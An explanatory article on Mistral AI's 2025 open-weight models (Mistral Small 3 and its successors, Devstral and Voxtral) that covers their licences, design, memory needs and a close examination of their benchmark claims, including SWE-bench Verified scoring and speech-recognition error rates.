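# Mistral AI's 2025 open releases: Mistral Small 3, Devstral and Voxtral

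## What did Mistral promise in January 2025, and what was Mistral Small 3?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta. The company first became known for releasing models freely. In September 2023 it let anyone download its first model, Mistral 7B, and use it for any purpose. It soon began to sell access to other models without releasing them, and in 2024 it also published some that businesses could download but needed a separate agreement to use. In January 2025 Mistral announced a return to freer terms. Later that year it released general text models, a coding model called Devstral and speech models called Voxtral under a permissive licence, but kept others closed, including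 Mistral Medium 3.

### Open weights and two licences

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. When a developer publishes those numbers, the model has open weights. Anyone with a suitable computer can run it without the developer's help, and can fine-tune it, which means changing it by training it further on narrower data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers send their text to the developer's computers through an API (a programming interface) and usually pay by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word.

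Mistral calls its downloadable models "open source", but it publishes less than many programmers would expect from that term. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, could not estimate how much computation went into any Mistral model because they did not know how many tokens it was trained on.

What a user may do with a downloaded model also depends on its licence. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, permits commercial use, modification and redistribution by businesses of any size. The Mistral Research License (MRL) permits only personal, scientific or academic research with no direct or indirect link to business. An employee may not use an MRL model in daily work or in a proof of concept that is meant to earn money later. A company may not host the model for others, paid or free. The same limits cover fine-tuned versions and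 the model's output text. Anyone who wants broader rights must ask Mistral AI for another licence, which it grants at its "sole discretion". A user who breaks the MRL's terms can lose the licence and must then delete every copy.

Mistral used both licences within a week in July 2024. According to Mistral AI's *Changelog*, it released Mistral Nemo on 18 July and Mistral Large 2 on 24 July. Mistral AI's *Model weights*, a page of its documentation, lists Nemo (12 billion parameters, or 12B) under Apache 2.0 and Large 2 (123B) under the MRL. A start-up could download both models but could build a commercial product only on Nemo.

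The company had explained its reasons two months earlier, when it introduced a similar "non-production" licence for the coding model Codestral. Mistral AI wrote that it was glad partners built "high-margin products" on its models, but that this "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". It then applied the restriction to its smaller models too. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 2.0* (2024), the card for the September 2024 model that Small 3 replaced, lists the model's licence as the MRL.

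### The pledge of 30 January 2025

In the last paragraph of *Mistral Small 3* (2025), the announcement of the new model, Mistral AI said it was "renewing our commitment" to the Apache 2.0 licence for its general-purpose models and would progressively move away from the MRL. People could download the weights and would be free to modify and use them in any capacity. But Mistral also promised additional commercial models, to complement what it contributed to the community, for customers who needed specialized capabilities such as more speed and context, knowledge of a particular domain, or task-specific models like code completion.

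The promise to move "progressively" sets no date, and "general purpose" is not defined. Mistral did not relicense its older models at once, and in July 2025 or later its documentation still listed Mistral Large, Pixtral Large and Ministral 8B under the MRL. The reservation is also broad, since speed and context are hardly specialities in the way that code completion is. A faster general model, or one that can take in longer documents, could count as either general purpose or specialised.

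The pledge can also be read in two ways. Read strictly, it commits Mistral to releasing every general-purpose model it makes with open weights under Apache 2.0, while a looser reading lets Mistral keep some of these models closed as long as those it publishes carry Apache 2.0 and not the MRL. The sentence about downloadable weights favours the strict reading, because it makes no exception for large or expensive models. The difference began to matter in May 2025, when Mistral released Medium 3 as a closed model. In an early response, *Mistral Small 3*, the software developer Willison (2025) welcomed the change but said only that Mistral seemed to be leaving the MRL behind "at least for their core models".

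Earlier that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In its announcement, Mistral called R1 "a great and complementary piece of open-source technology" and presented Small 3 as a partner to such large reasoning models, but it did not connect the licence to DeepSeek. R1's free release may have led Mistral to loosen its own terms, but this is a guess based on the dates.

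### How Mistral built Small 3

Small 3 has 24B parameters, and Mistral designed it for speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it must run its layers one after another, so a model with many layers stays slow even when many chips share the work. Mistral gave Small 3 "far fewer layers than competing models". For the same number of parameters, a model with fewer layers has larger layers, and a graphics processor (GPU) can do the arithmetic inside each layer largely in parallel.

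Mistral said Mistral Small 3 generates 150 tokens a second, more than three times as fast as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the same hardware. A 600-token answer takes four seconds at that speed and twelve seconds at a third of it. Model size alone probably explains much of the gap. Llama has 2.9 times as many parameters, so a chip that spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory would take about 2.9 times as long to generate each token.

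Mistral published the model in two versions. The base version was only pretrained, which means it learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. The instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow requests and is the one to use for chat. Developers who want to make their own variant often prefer the base version.

Mistral trained Small 3 without reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training reinforces whatever led to the good ones, or synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. Both are common in training. Mistral described Small 3 as "earlier in the model production pipeline" than R1 and invited others to add reasoning. Some did so within weeks, and in March Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.1* (2025) singled out DeepHermes 24B, a reasoning model that the group Nous Research had built on Small 3. Mistral then built its own small reasoning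 model from Small 3.1. According to its model card, Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 2506*, the company trained Small 3.1 on worked reasoning from the larger Magistral Medium and then applied reinforcement learning.

Mistral also left safety training to others. The company states in its documentation that its open models "are not tuned for safety" so that users can set up moderation to suit their own case.

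### The claims and the tests behind them

Mistral claimed a score of over 81% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and said that the instruction-tuned model was "on par" with Llama 3.3 70B. Mistral ran every model in the comparison through the same internal evaluation pipeline. This is fairer than copying each rival's published figure, because small differences in prompting can change a score, but the results still depend on Mistral's set-up. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers on three of the tests.

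An outside vendor also showed evaluators anonymous answers from Small 3 and a competitor to more than 1,000 coding and general prompts, and asked which they preferred. Data Phoenix's *Mistral AI releases Mistral Small 3, a fast, efficient 24B parameter model* reports that evaluators strongly preferred Small 3 to Google's Gemma 2 27B on general prompts, and to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B on both coding and general prompts. The result against GPT-4o mini was closer, with evaluators choosing the OpenAI model slightly over 40% of the time on general prompts. Keeping the answers anonymous strengthens the test, but the prompts are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat it. Mistral AI also conceded that human judgements sometimes "starkly differ" from public benchmarks.

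Independent results support the MMLU figure. The Allen Institute, a competitor with little reason to favor Mistral, used its own test suite and measured 80.7 on MMLU for the 24B base model, and an average of 75.2 over ten benchmarks. Its own OLMo 2 32B scored 74.9 and 73.3, though it clearly beat Mistral's model on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall (50.2 against 42.3).

The testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated the instruction-tuned version. Design for Online's *Mistral Small 3* reproduces the firm's scores: 65.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU; 46.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and 8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The low AIME score is about what would be expected of a model without reasoning training.

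Parity with Llama 3.3 70B is harder to confirm. The nearest outside check is *LongBench Pro* (2026), which tests only work with long documents, in two languages, and includes a later version, Small 3.2. That version scores 37.3 and Llama 3.3 70B scores 31.9. Mistral's Large model of November 2024, which has five times as many parameters as Small 3.2, scores 31.7.

### Why 24B fits on one graphics card

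To run a model at full speed, a computer has to hold all its parameters in fast memory. The space they take is simple to work out:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits each, so Small 3's 24 billion parameters need 24 × 16 ÷ 8 = 48 GB, more than any ordinary gaming card has. Quantisation shrinks the model by rounding each parameter more coarsely. At 4 bits, each parameter can take only 16 values instead of 65,536, so the model loses some accuracy but shrinks to 12 GB. It then fits on either of the machines Mistral named, an RTX 4090 (a consumer graphics card with 24 GB) or a MacBook with 32 GB.

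Actual memory needs are somewhat higher. Mistral's documentation lists a minimum of 60 GB of GPU memory for its 24B models without compression, since the card must also hold working data about the conversation. The compressed copy Willison downloaded on release day was 14 GB, or about 4.7 bits per parameter, because practical 4-bit formats keep some numbers at higher precision. That leaves 10 GB of a 24 GB card for the conversation.

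### The successors: 3.1, 3.2 and 4

Mistral released Small 3.1 on 17 March 2025, again under Apache 2.0 and in base and instruction-tuned versions. The model kept the 24B size, added the ability to read images, and raised the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once, from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. Less than seven weeks earlier, Mistral had named increased context among the things customers might have to pay for, so on this point it gave away more than it had pledged. Its benchmark comparisons were looser than those for Small 3, because it used other companies' published numbers where it could and ran its own tests only for the rest.

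Mistral described Small 3.2, released on 20 June 2025, as a "minor update". Red Hat AI's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*, which reproduces Mistral's model card, lists a rise from 19.6% to 43.1% on Arena Hard v2, a test of answers to difficult chat prompts. The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, barely changed (80.62% to 80.50%), and the score on the image benchmark MMMU fell from 64.0% to 62.5%. Mistral also reported half as many "infinite generations", in which the model repeats itself without end, but its own figures show a 39% reduction, from 2.11% to 1.29%.

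Mistral Small 3.2 is an open model, although some public lists of Mistral's models wrongly describe it as proprietary. Mistral AI's official model card, *Mistral Small 3.2*, labels it "Open" and "Apache 2.0", and VentureBeat's *Mistral just updated its open source Small model from 3.1 to 3.2* reported the same licence at the time.

In Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), published on 16 March 2026, the company kept the Apache 2.0 licence and said that it wished to "reaffirm our commitment to open-source models". Unlike Small 3, Small 4 has a mixture-of-experts design. Its 119B parameters include 128 sub-networks, called experts, and it sends each token through only four of them. This reduces computation, because each token uses only about 6B parameters. But the model may send the next token to different experts, so all 119B parameters have to be in memory. Even at 4 bits they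 take 119 × 4 ÷ 8 = 59.5 GB, which is about five times as much as Small 3 and far more than a 24 GB card can hold. Mistral's stated minimum is data-centre equipment, either four NVIDIA HGX H100s, two HGX H200s or one DGX B200. Mistral offers a 4-bit version, but in *Mistral Small 4* it warns users to expect weaker results on long texts.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Context window | Licence | On Mistral's API |
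|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | September 2024 | 22B | 11 GB | 32k | MRL | Retired 30 November 2025 |
| Small 3 | January 2025 | 24B | 12 GB | 32k | Apache 2.0 | Retired 30 November 2025 |
| Small 3.1 | March 2025 | 24B | 12 GB | 128k | Apache 2.0 | Retired 30 November 2025 |
| Small 3.2 | June 2025 | 24B | 12 GB | 128k | Apache 2.0 | Deprecated 30 April 2026 |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | 119B (6B active) | 60 GB | 256k | Apache 2.0 | Current |

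### When the API ends and the files remain

Mistral stopped serving Small 3 on 30 November 2025, ten months after its release, according to Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Small 3.0* (2025). Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, requests to a retired model fail with a 404 ("not found") error. Businesses that had used Small 3 only through Mistral's service had to change models or find another host.

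Nothing changed for anyone who had downloaded the weights, because the files run without contacting Mistral and the rights under Apache 2.0 do not expire. Other companies may also keep selling the model. According to NVIDIA's *mistral-small-24b-instruct*, NVIDIA packaged a copy for customers to run on their own machines. On 5 April 2026, the price tracker losclouds' *Mistral Small 3* still listed the model as active through the reseller OpenRouter, at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens. Mistral had charged $0.10 and $0.30 at launch.

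Small 2 left the API on the same day. Downloaded copies of its weights also still work, but its licence lets only researchers use them freely. A company that had relied on Mistral's paid service could not simply switch to a downloaded copy, and no outside host could offer the model without Mistral's agreement.

Downloadable weights also help when a model is first released. Mistral's API did not offer Small 3.2 until three days after its release. In *Mistral-Small 3.2*, Willison describes running the model on release day from a 15 GB compressed copy that another user had made and posted.

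Mistral AI has also retired or deprecated most of its other open models from 2025. Its cards for *Devstral Small 1.0* (2025) and *Magistral Small 1.0* (2025) give the same retirement date as Small 3's, and it deprecated *Devstral Small 1.1* (2025) in February 2026. But its *Models Overview* still lists Voxtral Small as a current model.

Mistral recommends Small 4 as the replacement for Small 3. API customers can switch by changing the model name in their code. Someone who runs Small 3 at home on one 24 GB card can't make that switch and will probably stay with the 24B models, which are getting old. The last general model of that size in the Small line is 3.2, and Mistral's suggested instructions for it give 1 October 2023 as its knowledge cutoff.

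## How was Devstral built, and what does its 46.8% score measure?

On 21 May 2025 Mistral released Devstral Small 1.0, a 24B model for programming, under Apache 2.0. Its January pledge had not covered specialised models, so the release again went beyond what Mistral had promised. In the model card, Mistral claimed that Devstral ranked first among open-source models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, with a score of 46.8%. For that score, Devstral could make up to three attempts at some problems. With a single attempt at each, it solves about 43%.

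### From completing code to fixing a project

A code-completion model suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. Mistral already had one, Codestral. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Devstral, powerful new open source SWE agent model*, some makers of editor plug-ins who wanted quick responses were already using it.

In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the login-checking function in Django, a framework for building websites, queried the database even when there was no username to look up. Django's developers fixed it by adding two lines to one file. A coding agent starts with only a description of the problem and a copy of the project. It has to find the right file, read it, make the change, test it, and revise it if it doesn't work. Wang and Neubig argued in *Devstral*, their launch post for the company All Hands AI, that language models were already excellent at writing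 standalone functions but struggled with this kind of work, which depends on relationships across a large codebase.

Devstral only writes text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, carries out its actions and returns the results. All Hands AI develops one called OpenHands. When Devstral writes a command, OpenHands runs it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and adds the output to the text the model reads next. Mistral and All Hands AI used OpenHands both to produce Devstral's training data and to test the finished model, which matters when comparing it with its rivals.

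### Training on recorded runs

Mistral built Devstral from Small 3.1 and removed the vision encoder, which processes images, because this kind of coding agent reads only text.

*Devstral* (2025), the joint technical report by Rozière, Neubig, Guinet and colleagues, describes the training that followed. The team ran an agent in SWE-Gym, a set of programming tasks with environments where an agent can run code. Each run produced a record of the agent's alternating reasoning and actions. The team then checked the agent's final patch (its proposed change to the code) with unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as it should.

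The team fine-tuned the model on these records in two stages, first on a large set of runs that had passed a rough filter, then only on runs that had passed the strictest filters. The first stage presumably gave the model many examples of how to use the tools, while the second steered it towards runs worth copying. The team also mixed in ordinary text so that the model would keep its general language ability.

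Up to this point the model had learned by imitation. The team then had the fine-tuned model attempt tasks itself, collected the new runs and trained it further with policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, which Mistral had not used for Small 3.

Rozière and colleagues do not say which model drove the agent in the first round, how many runs there were, what rules the filters used or how they scored runs during policy optimisation. People outside the two companies can fine-tune Devstral further, but they could not repeat its training from this description.

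Using SWE-Gym reduces the risk that Devstral was trained on the test problems. All Hands AI had used the same environments a month earlier to avoid such leakage, according to its *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*. But this precaution covers only the agent training. Mistral had pretrained the underlying model on a large body of text and code that it has not published, which could have included the SWE-bench problems and their solutions because they were already public.

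### How SWE-bench Verified marks an answer

Each problem pairs a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request, with the change that developers eventually made to resolve it. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests used for grading. One set fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix. The other passes both before and after, to catch a fix that breaks something else. The model sees neither set, and it gets credit only if its patch passes every test.

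OpenAI created the Verified version in August 2024 because the original benchmark contained many vague issues and unfair tests. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500. Each problem is therefore worth 0.2 percentage points, and a score of 46.8% means Devstral resolved 234 issues.

### Up to three attempts

Devstral did not resolve all 234 on its first attempt. Rozière and colleagues followed an OpenHands procedure that reruns some issues once or twice and generally prefers the later patch:

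| Attempt | Issues run | Issues resolved so far | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 215 | 43.0% |
| Second | 191 | 229 | 45.8% |
| Third | 121 | 234 | 46.8% |

They justify the procedure on the grounds that agents behave randomly. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, rounding differences on the graphics processor or a changed file timestamp can alter the course of a run. Averaging many full runs of the benchmark would smooth out this variation but cost much more. The OpenHands procedure took 812 runs, or about 1.6 per issue.

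But an average over full runs estimates how often Devstral succeeds on the first try, whereas the OpenHands procedure retries some runs, which can raise the score. Here it added 19 solved issues.

Using the hidden tests to decide which issues to rerun would have been a serious flaw, since a programmer with a new bug has no such tests. The rerun counts are evidence against this. The team reran only 191 of the 285 issues left unresolved after the first attempt and 121 of the 271 left after the second, so failing the hidden tests was not enough to trigger another attempt. An empty patch can't have been the only trigger, because only 38 first attempts produced one.

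How a run ended most likely triggered the reruns. An attempt stops when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit, and OpenHands can distinguish the two without checking whether the patch is correct. A separate experiment is consistent with this. When Rozière and colleagues ran Devstral three times on every issue at a temperature of 0.1 and counted any success, it resolved 58.8%. If every failed issue had been rerun, the score should have been close to that figure, but it was far lower, at 46.8%.

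If that is right, users can get the same benefit by restarting any run that doesn't finish. The 46.8% is then a fair estimate for an agent with automatic restarts, and 43% is the estimate for a single run.

### More steps and more tries

Devstral resolved 36.8% of the issues with a limit of 30 steps per attempt and 46.8% with a limit of 50. Doubling the limit to 100 brought no further improvement. Rozière and colleagues conclude that by step 50 the model has usually either solved the problem or met a difficulty that more steps won't overcome. Anyone who pays by the token can therefore stop a run at 50 steps and expect to lose little.

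They also varied the temperature, this time without the restart procedure. A higher temperature makes the model's choices more random.

| Temperature | Resolved in one try | Resolved in at least one of four tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 62.0% |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 62.2% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 59.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.6% | 60.4% |

The single-try results hardly vary with temperature, so 43% looks reliable. Rozière and colleagues were surprised that repeated tries helped more at low temperatures, because greater randomness should produce more varied solutions. But the best and worst four-try results differ by only 14 issues, and temperature 1.0 did better than 0.7, so the pattern may be due to chance.

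The rise from 43% to about 62% shows that Devstral can often find a correct fix that it misses the first time. A user benefits only if they can recognise the correct patch among the four. All Hands AI had already built a system to select patches generated with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic. The system generated several patches, discarded those that failed the tests it had access to, and used a second model, a "critic", to choose among the rest. With five attempts, the score rose from 60.6% to 66.4%.

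Devstral is also cheap enough to run several times on the same task. Mistral charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. According to Wang and Neubig, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 30 times as much for input and 50 times as much for output. Four Devstral runs would normally cost much less than one Claude run, but they would not match Claude's success rate without a reliable way to choose the right patch.

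### Which comparisons are fair?

Mistral and All Hands AI said Devstral beat the previous open-source record by more than six points and GPT-4.1-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, by more than 20 points. The scores they compared came from different scaffolds. The table also includes OpenHands-LM, an earlier open model. Its score on OpenHands appears in *daVinci-Env* (2026), a paper on building training environments for coding agents.

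| Model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 1.0, with reruns | OpenHands | 46.8% |
| Devstral Small 1.0, first attempt | OpenHands | 43.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic's own | 40.6% |
| SWE-smith-LM 32B | SWE-agent | 40.2% |
| OpenHands-LM 32B | OpenHands | 37.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI's own | 23.6% |

Changing the scaffold can shift a score by more than most of these gaps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% with a minimal scaffold and 63.7% with its developer's own. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, solved 54% of a 50-problem subset with SWE-agent and 6% with a general-purpose scaffold. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold.

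Devstral's 6.2-point lead over Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore weak evidence that Devstral is the better model. The lead falls to 2.4 points, or 12 issues, if only Devstral's first attempt counts. The claimed open-source record is similarly weak evidence, because it relies on a comparison with SWE-smith-LM's score using SWE-agent. Devstral's lead over GPT-4.1-mini is much larger, so a difference in scaffolds is less likely to explain all of it.

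Devstral's other rivals, Alibaba's Qwen 3 (235B parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671B), ran on OpenHands under the same rerun procedure. Devstral beat both, although they are about 10 and 28 times its size. This is the best-controlled comparison that Mistral and All Hands AI published, but it still favours Devstral, which was trained on runs recorded in OpenHands. The larger models were general-purpose and might have done better with another scaffold. DeepSeek-V3's results elsewhere vary widely. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team measured 24% with SWE-agent on its 50 problems, while *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists 42% with the Agentless scaffold. The two tests may have used different releases of the model, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

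OpenHands-LM is probably the most informative comparison, since it was also trained for agent work and ran on the same scaffold. On its first attempt, Devstral beats it by 5.8 points with three-quarters of the parameters. That is a solid advance, but smaller than the headline claims suggest.

There is little outside evidence about Devstral 1.0 itself. Willison (2025), in *Devstral*, wrote on release day that he is "always suspicious" of claims that small models beat much larger ones, and tried a 14 GB compressed copy on his own computer. Such a trial can show that the model runs and is useful, but it can't confirm a score on 500 issues. The evidence for the 46.8% is still the tests by the two companies that built the model.

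### Devstral Small 1.1

Devstral's close fit with OpenHands was also a weakness, because many programmers use other scaffolds. In July 2025 Mistral and All Hands AI released Devstral Small 1.1, also called Devstral Small 2507, which has the same number of parameters and new training data.

Rozière and colleagues created a variety of "pseudo-scaffolds" to train the model on more than one set of conventions. They also taught it two ways to request a tool. In one, the model writes the request between XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets. In the other, Mistral's own function-calling format, it names a tool and supplies the inputs in a fixed structure. A scaffold designed for one format may not be able to read the other, in which case a sensible action never runs. Finally, the team adjusted the filter that selected runs for the first stage of fine-tuning.

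Version 1.1 raised the score to 53.6%, according to The Decoder's *Mistral says its latest coding model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro*, by solving 34 more issues than version 1.0. The larger Devstral Medium, released alongside it but kept closed, scored 61.6%. Rozière and colleagues credit the improvement to better data and mention careful experiments on how to prepare it, but they publish no results that separate the three changes and no breakdown by scaffold. The higher score therefore does not show that version 1.1 adapts better to unfamiliar software, which was the purpose of the pseudo-scaffolds.

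### How good a test is SWE-bench Verified?

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently over 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the issue. In one case the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution failed if it gave the function another name. Other tests checked for features that were not part of the issue.

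The percentage is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Devstral 1.0 failed 266, so these faults can explain less than a third of its failures. The faults matter more for the strongest models. If a model without inside knowledge can't solve the 82 faulty problems, its score can't go much above 84%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, from June 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 highest at 82.6%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.0%.

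OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line Django fix from a short hint, and models from Anthropic and Google reproduced other solutions in similar detail. OpenAI did not test Devstral, but the fixes were public, so Mistral's pretraining data may well have included some of them. The same is true of Devstral's rivals, so this casts more doubt on the absolute score than on the ranking.

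OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its 731 public problems require longer work, and the best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those problems were broken too, and it withdrew its recommendation.

Researchers still use Verified, especially for smaller open models whose scores are well below the ceiling. *SWE-OPD* (2026), a November paper on training coding agents, reports results on it alongside Pro and a multilingual test. Devstral no longer leads its size class on Verified. By March 2026, *daVinci-Env* listed a 32B model at 59.8% on OpenHands and another model with about 30B parameters at 64.0%. Both scored higher than Devstral Small 1.0 and 1.1.

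## How does Voxtral process speech, and how accurate is it?

Mistral built Voxtral Small from Small 3.1, as it did Devstral, but added a part that processes sound. It released Voxtral Small and a smaller version, Voxtral Mini, on 15 July 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both can transcribe, translate and summarise recordings and answer questions about them, and users can speak their requests instead of typing them.

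In Mistral's own tests, Voxtral Small transcribes more accurately than Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open model, on almost everything. Its record against the best closed services is mixed. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "book a table for nine" and the transcript reads "book table for five", one of the five spoken words is missing and another is wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%.

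### From sound to text

*Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo et al., 2025) describes a model with three components. The first is an audio encoder based on Whisper large-v3. Software converts the recording into a spectrogram, a grid showing the sound's strength in 128 frequency bands, with a new column every hundredth of a second. The encoder halves the number of columns and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that moment of sound, producing 50 embeddings per second of audio.

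Voxtral uses Whisper's encoder, which takes exactly 30 seconds of audio, so it cuts longer recordings into 30-second chunks, encodes each one separately and joins the results. It pads anything shorter to 30 seconds, so a five-second question takes as much computation to encode as a 30-second one. Liu and colleagues tried training without the padding. The error rate barely changed on English but rose by half a percentage point on French, so they kept the padding.

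The language model treats each embedding as one token, and at 50 per second a long recording would not fit in Voxtral's context window of 32,000 tokens. The second component, a small network called an adapter, solves this by merging every four embeddings into one. For a 40-minute recording, the numbers are:

without the adapter: 40 × 60 × 50 = 120,000 tokens

with the adapter: 40 × 60 × 12.5 = 30,000 tokens

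Forty minutes of audio leaves about 2,000 tokens for a question and its answer, which is enough for a summary but not for a full transcript. This probably explains why the model card, Mistral's *Voxtral Small 1.0 (24B)*, gives a limit of 40 minutes for understanding but only 30 for transcription. Thirty minutes of audio takes 22,500 tokens and leaves about 9,500 for the text.

Liu and colleagues chose the factor of four by experiment. Merging embeddings in twos or fours did little harm to transcription, while merging them in eights raised the French error rate by more than one point. On Llama QA, a set of spoken questions, merging in fours scored 1.5 points higher than not merging. Liu and colleagues suggest that at this rate an audio token carries about as much information as a text token, which suits a language model first trained on text.

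The third component, the language model, reads the audio tokens together with any typed text and writes the reply. Voxtral Small uses Small 3.1, and Voxtral Mini uses Ministral 3B, a Mistral model for phones and other small devices. Mistral advertised Mini as a 3B model, but its language model has 4.0B parameters, including text embeddings, and the encoder and adapter bring the total to 4.7B. At 16 bits per parameter, Mini takes up 9.4 GB, compared with 6 GB for a model with 3B parameters. Small has 24.3B parameters and needs about 55 GB of GPU memory without compression.

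### Two ways of pairing sound with text

Small 3.1 and Ministral 3B could not interpret audio tokens, so Mistral pretrained them further. The team cut recordings into short segments and matched each one with its transcript. If a recording had no transcript, the team generated one with a speech recognition model.

Mistral then arranged the segments in two patterns. In the repetition pattern, a segment's audio comes before its own transcript, so the model learns to transcribe speech. In the continuation pattern, the audio of the first segment comes before the text of the second, then the audio of the third before the text of the fourth, and so on. Suppose a speaker says "The train was late" and then "so we missed the start". Given the audio of the first phrase, the model learns to write that same phrase in the repetition pattern and the second phrase in the continuation pattern. It can't predict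 the second phrase well without using the meaning of what came before. Since either text could reasonably follow the audio, a marker before the text indicates which one to produce.

Liu and colleagues varied the mix of the two patterns to test what each contributes. A model trained only on repetition transcribed well but scored close to zero on Llama QA, presumably because it had learned to write questions down instead of answering them. A model trained only on continuation answered well, but its WER was nearly 60%. An even mix did about as well on each task as the better single-pattern model, so Mistral used it for Voxtral, adding ordinary text to preserve what the language model could already do.

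Mistral made one exception, a Mini-sized model that it trained on repetition alone and sold as Voxtral Mini Transcribe. TestingCatalog's *Mistral released Voxtral* (2025) describes this model as available only through the API. On short English recordings, its error rate is 6.43%, slightly lower than the open Mini's 6.79%.

### Why Mistral held back one version of Small

Mistral trained Small 3 without synthetic data but relied heavily on it to fine-tune Voxtral. The team used its larger model, Mistral Large, to generate questions and answers from transcripts of recordings up to about 40 minutes long, phrased as if they were based on the audio itself. For spoken requests, the team converted written prompts into artificial speech. A model trained only on artificial voices performed poorly on real ones, especially accented ones, and often transcribed spoken questions instead of answering them.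 The team therefore also took real questions from long recordings and used Mistral Large to generate the answers.

The last training stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model trains on pairs of answers to the same request, and each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Ordinary DPO uses pairs assembled beforehand. In the online variant, the current model writes both answers and a separate reward model ranks them, so the training addresses mistakes the model is still making. Mistral's reward model works only with text, so it received a transcript instead of the recording and could judge facts and style but not a speaker's tone.

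To measure the effect, another language model graded answers to questions about recordings of up to 19 minutes. It marked whether each answer was correct and helpful, and scored it from 0 to 5.

| Version | Answers judged helpful | Average grade | WER, short English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini, before DPO | 83.5% | 3.92 | 6.77% |
| Mini, online DPO (released) | 85.6% | 4.08 | 6.79% |
| Small, before DPO (released) | 86.6% | 4.16 | 6.31% |
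| Small, online DPO | 88.3% | 4.38 | 6.50% |

Small's 1.7-point rise in helpful answers is uncertain, because the judge's verdicts on the DPO version varied by about two points between rounds of marking. The improvement in grade is clearer, at 0.22 with a variation of about 0.06. But DPO also added roughly two errors per thousand words to Small's transcripts, and Mistral released the earlier version as the default. That choice also helped Mistral's marketing, because the DPO version would have lost first place to Scribe, a closed transcription service from ElevenLabs that averages 6.41% on the same recordings.

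### Checking the claims of first place

In *Voxtral*, Willison (2025) quotes Mistral's launch claims that Voxtral "comprehensively outperforms" Whisper large-v3 and beats GPT-4o mini Transcribe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, closed models from OpenAI and Google, "across all tasks". Mistral also claimed the best results of any model on short English recordings and on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The averages below, in per cent, come from Liu and colleagues' detailed results. FLEURS is another set of sentences read aloud, here in nine languages.

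| Model | Short English | Long English | Common Voice | FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small | 6.31 | 11.02 | 5.65 | 5.11 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe | 6.43 | 10.85 | 6.32 | 5.54 |
| Voxtral Mini | 6.79 | 10.73 | 7.83 | 7.08 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe | 6.41 | 8.28 | 5.87 | 4.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.04 | 9.45 | 8.77 | 7.04 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 8.85 | 11.18 | 12.30 | 5.72 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.69 | 11.48 | 14.09 | 8.29 |

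The results in Liu and colleagues' paper largely support the claim about Whisper. Voxtral Small beats Whisper in 31 of the 33 results, each of which covers one test or one language. The exceptions are Arabic on Common Voice and Dutch audiobooks.

The claim about Gemini is wrong for long recordings, which here are company earnings calls cut into ten-minute pieces so that the closed services would accept them. Gemini makes fewer errors on these than any of the three Voxtral models, and Scribe makes fewer still. Voxtral Small, the largest of the three, does worst. Liu and colleagues repeat the mistake when they write that Mini Transcribe surpasses Gemini "across all tasks".

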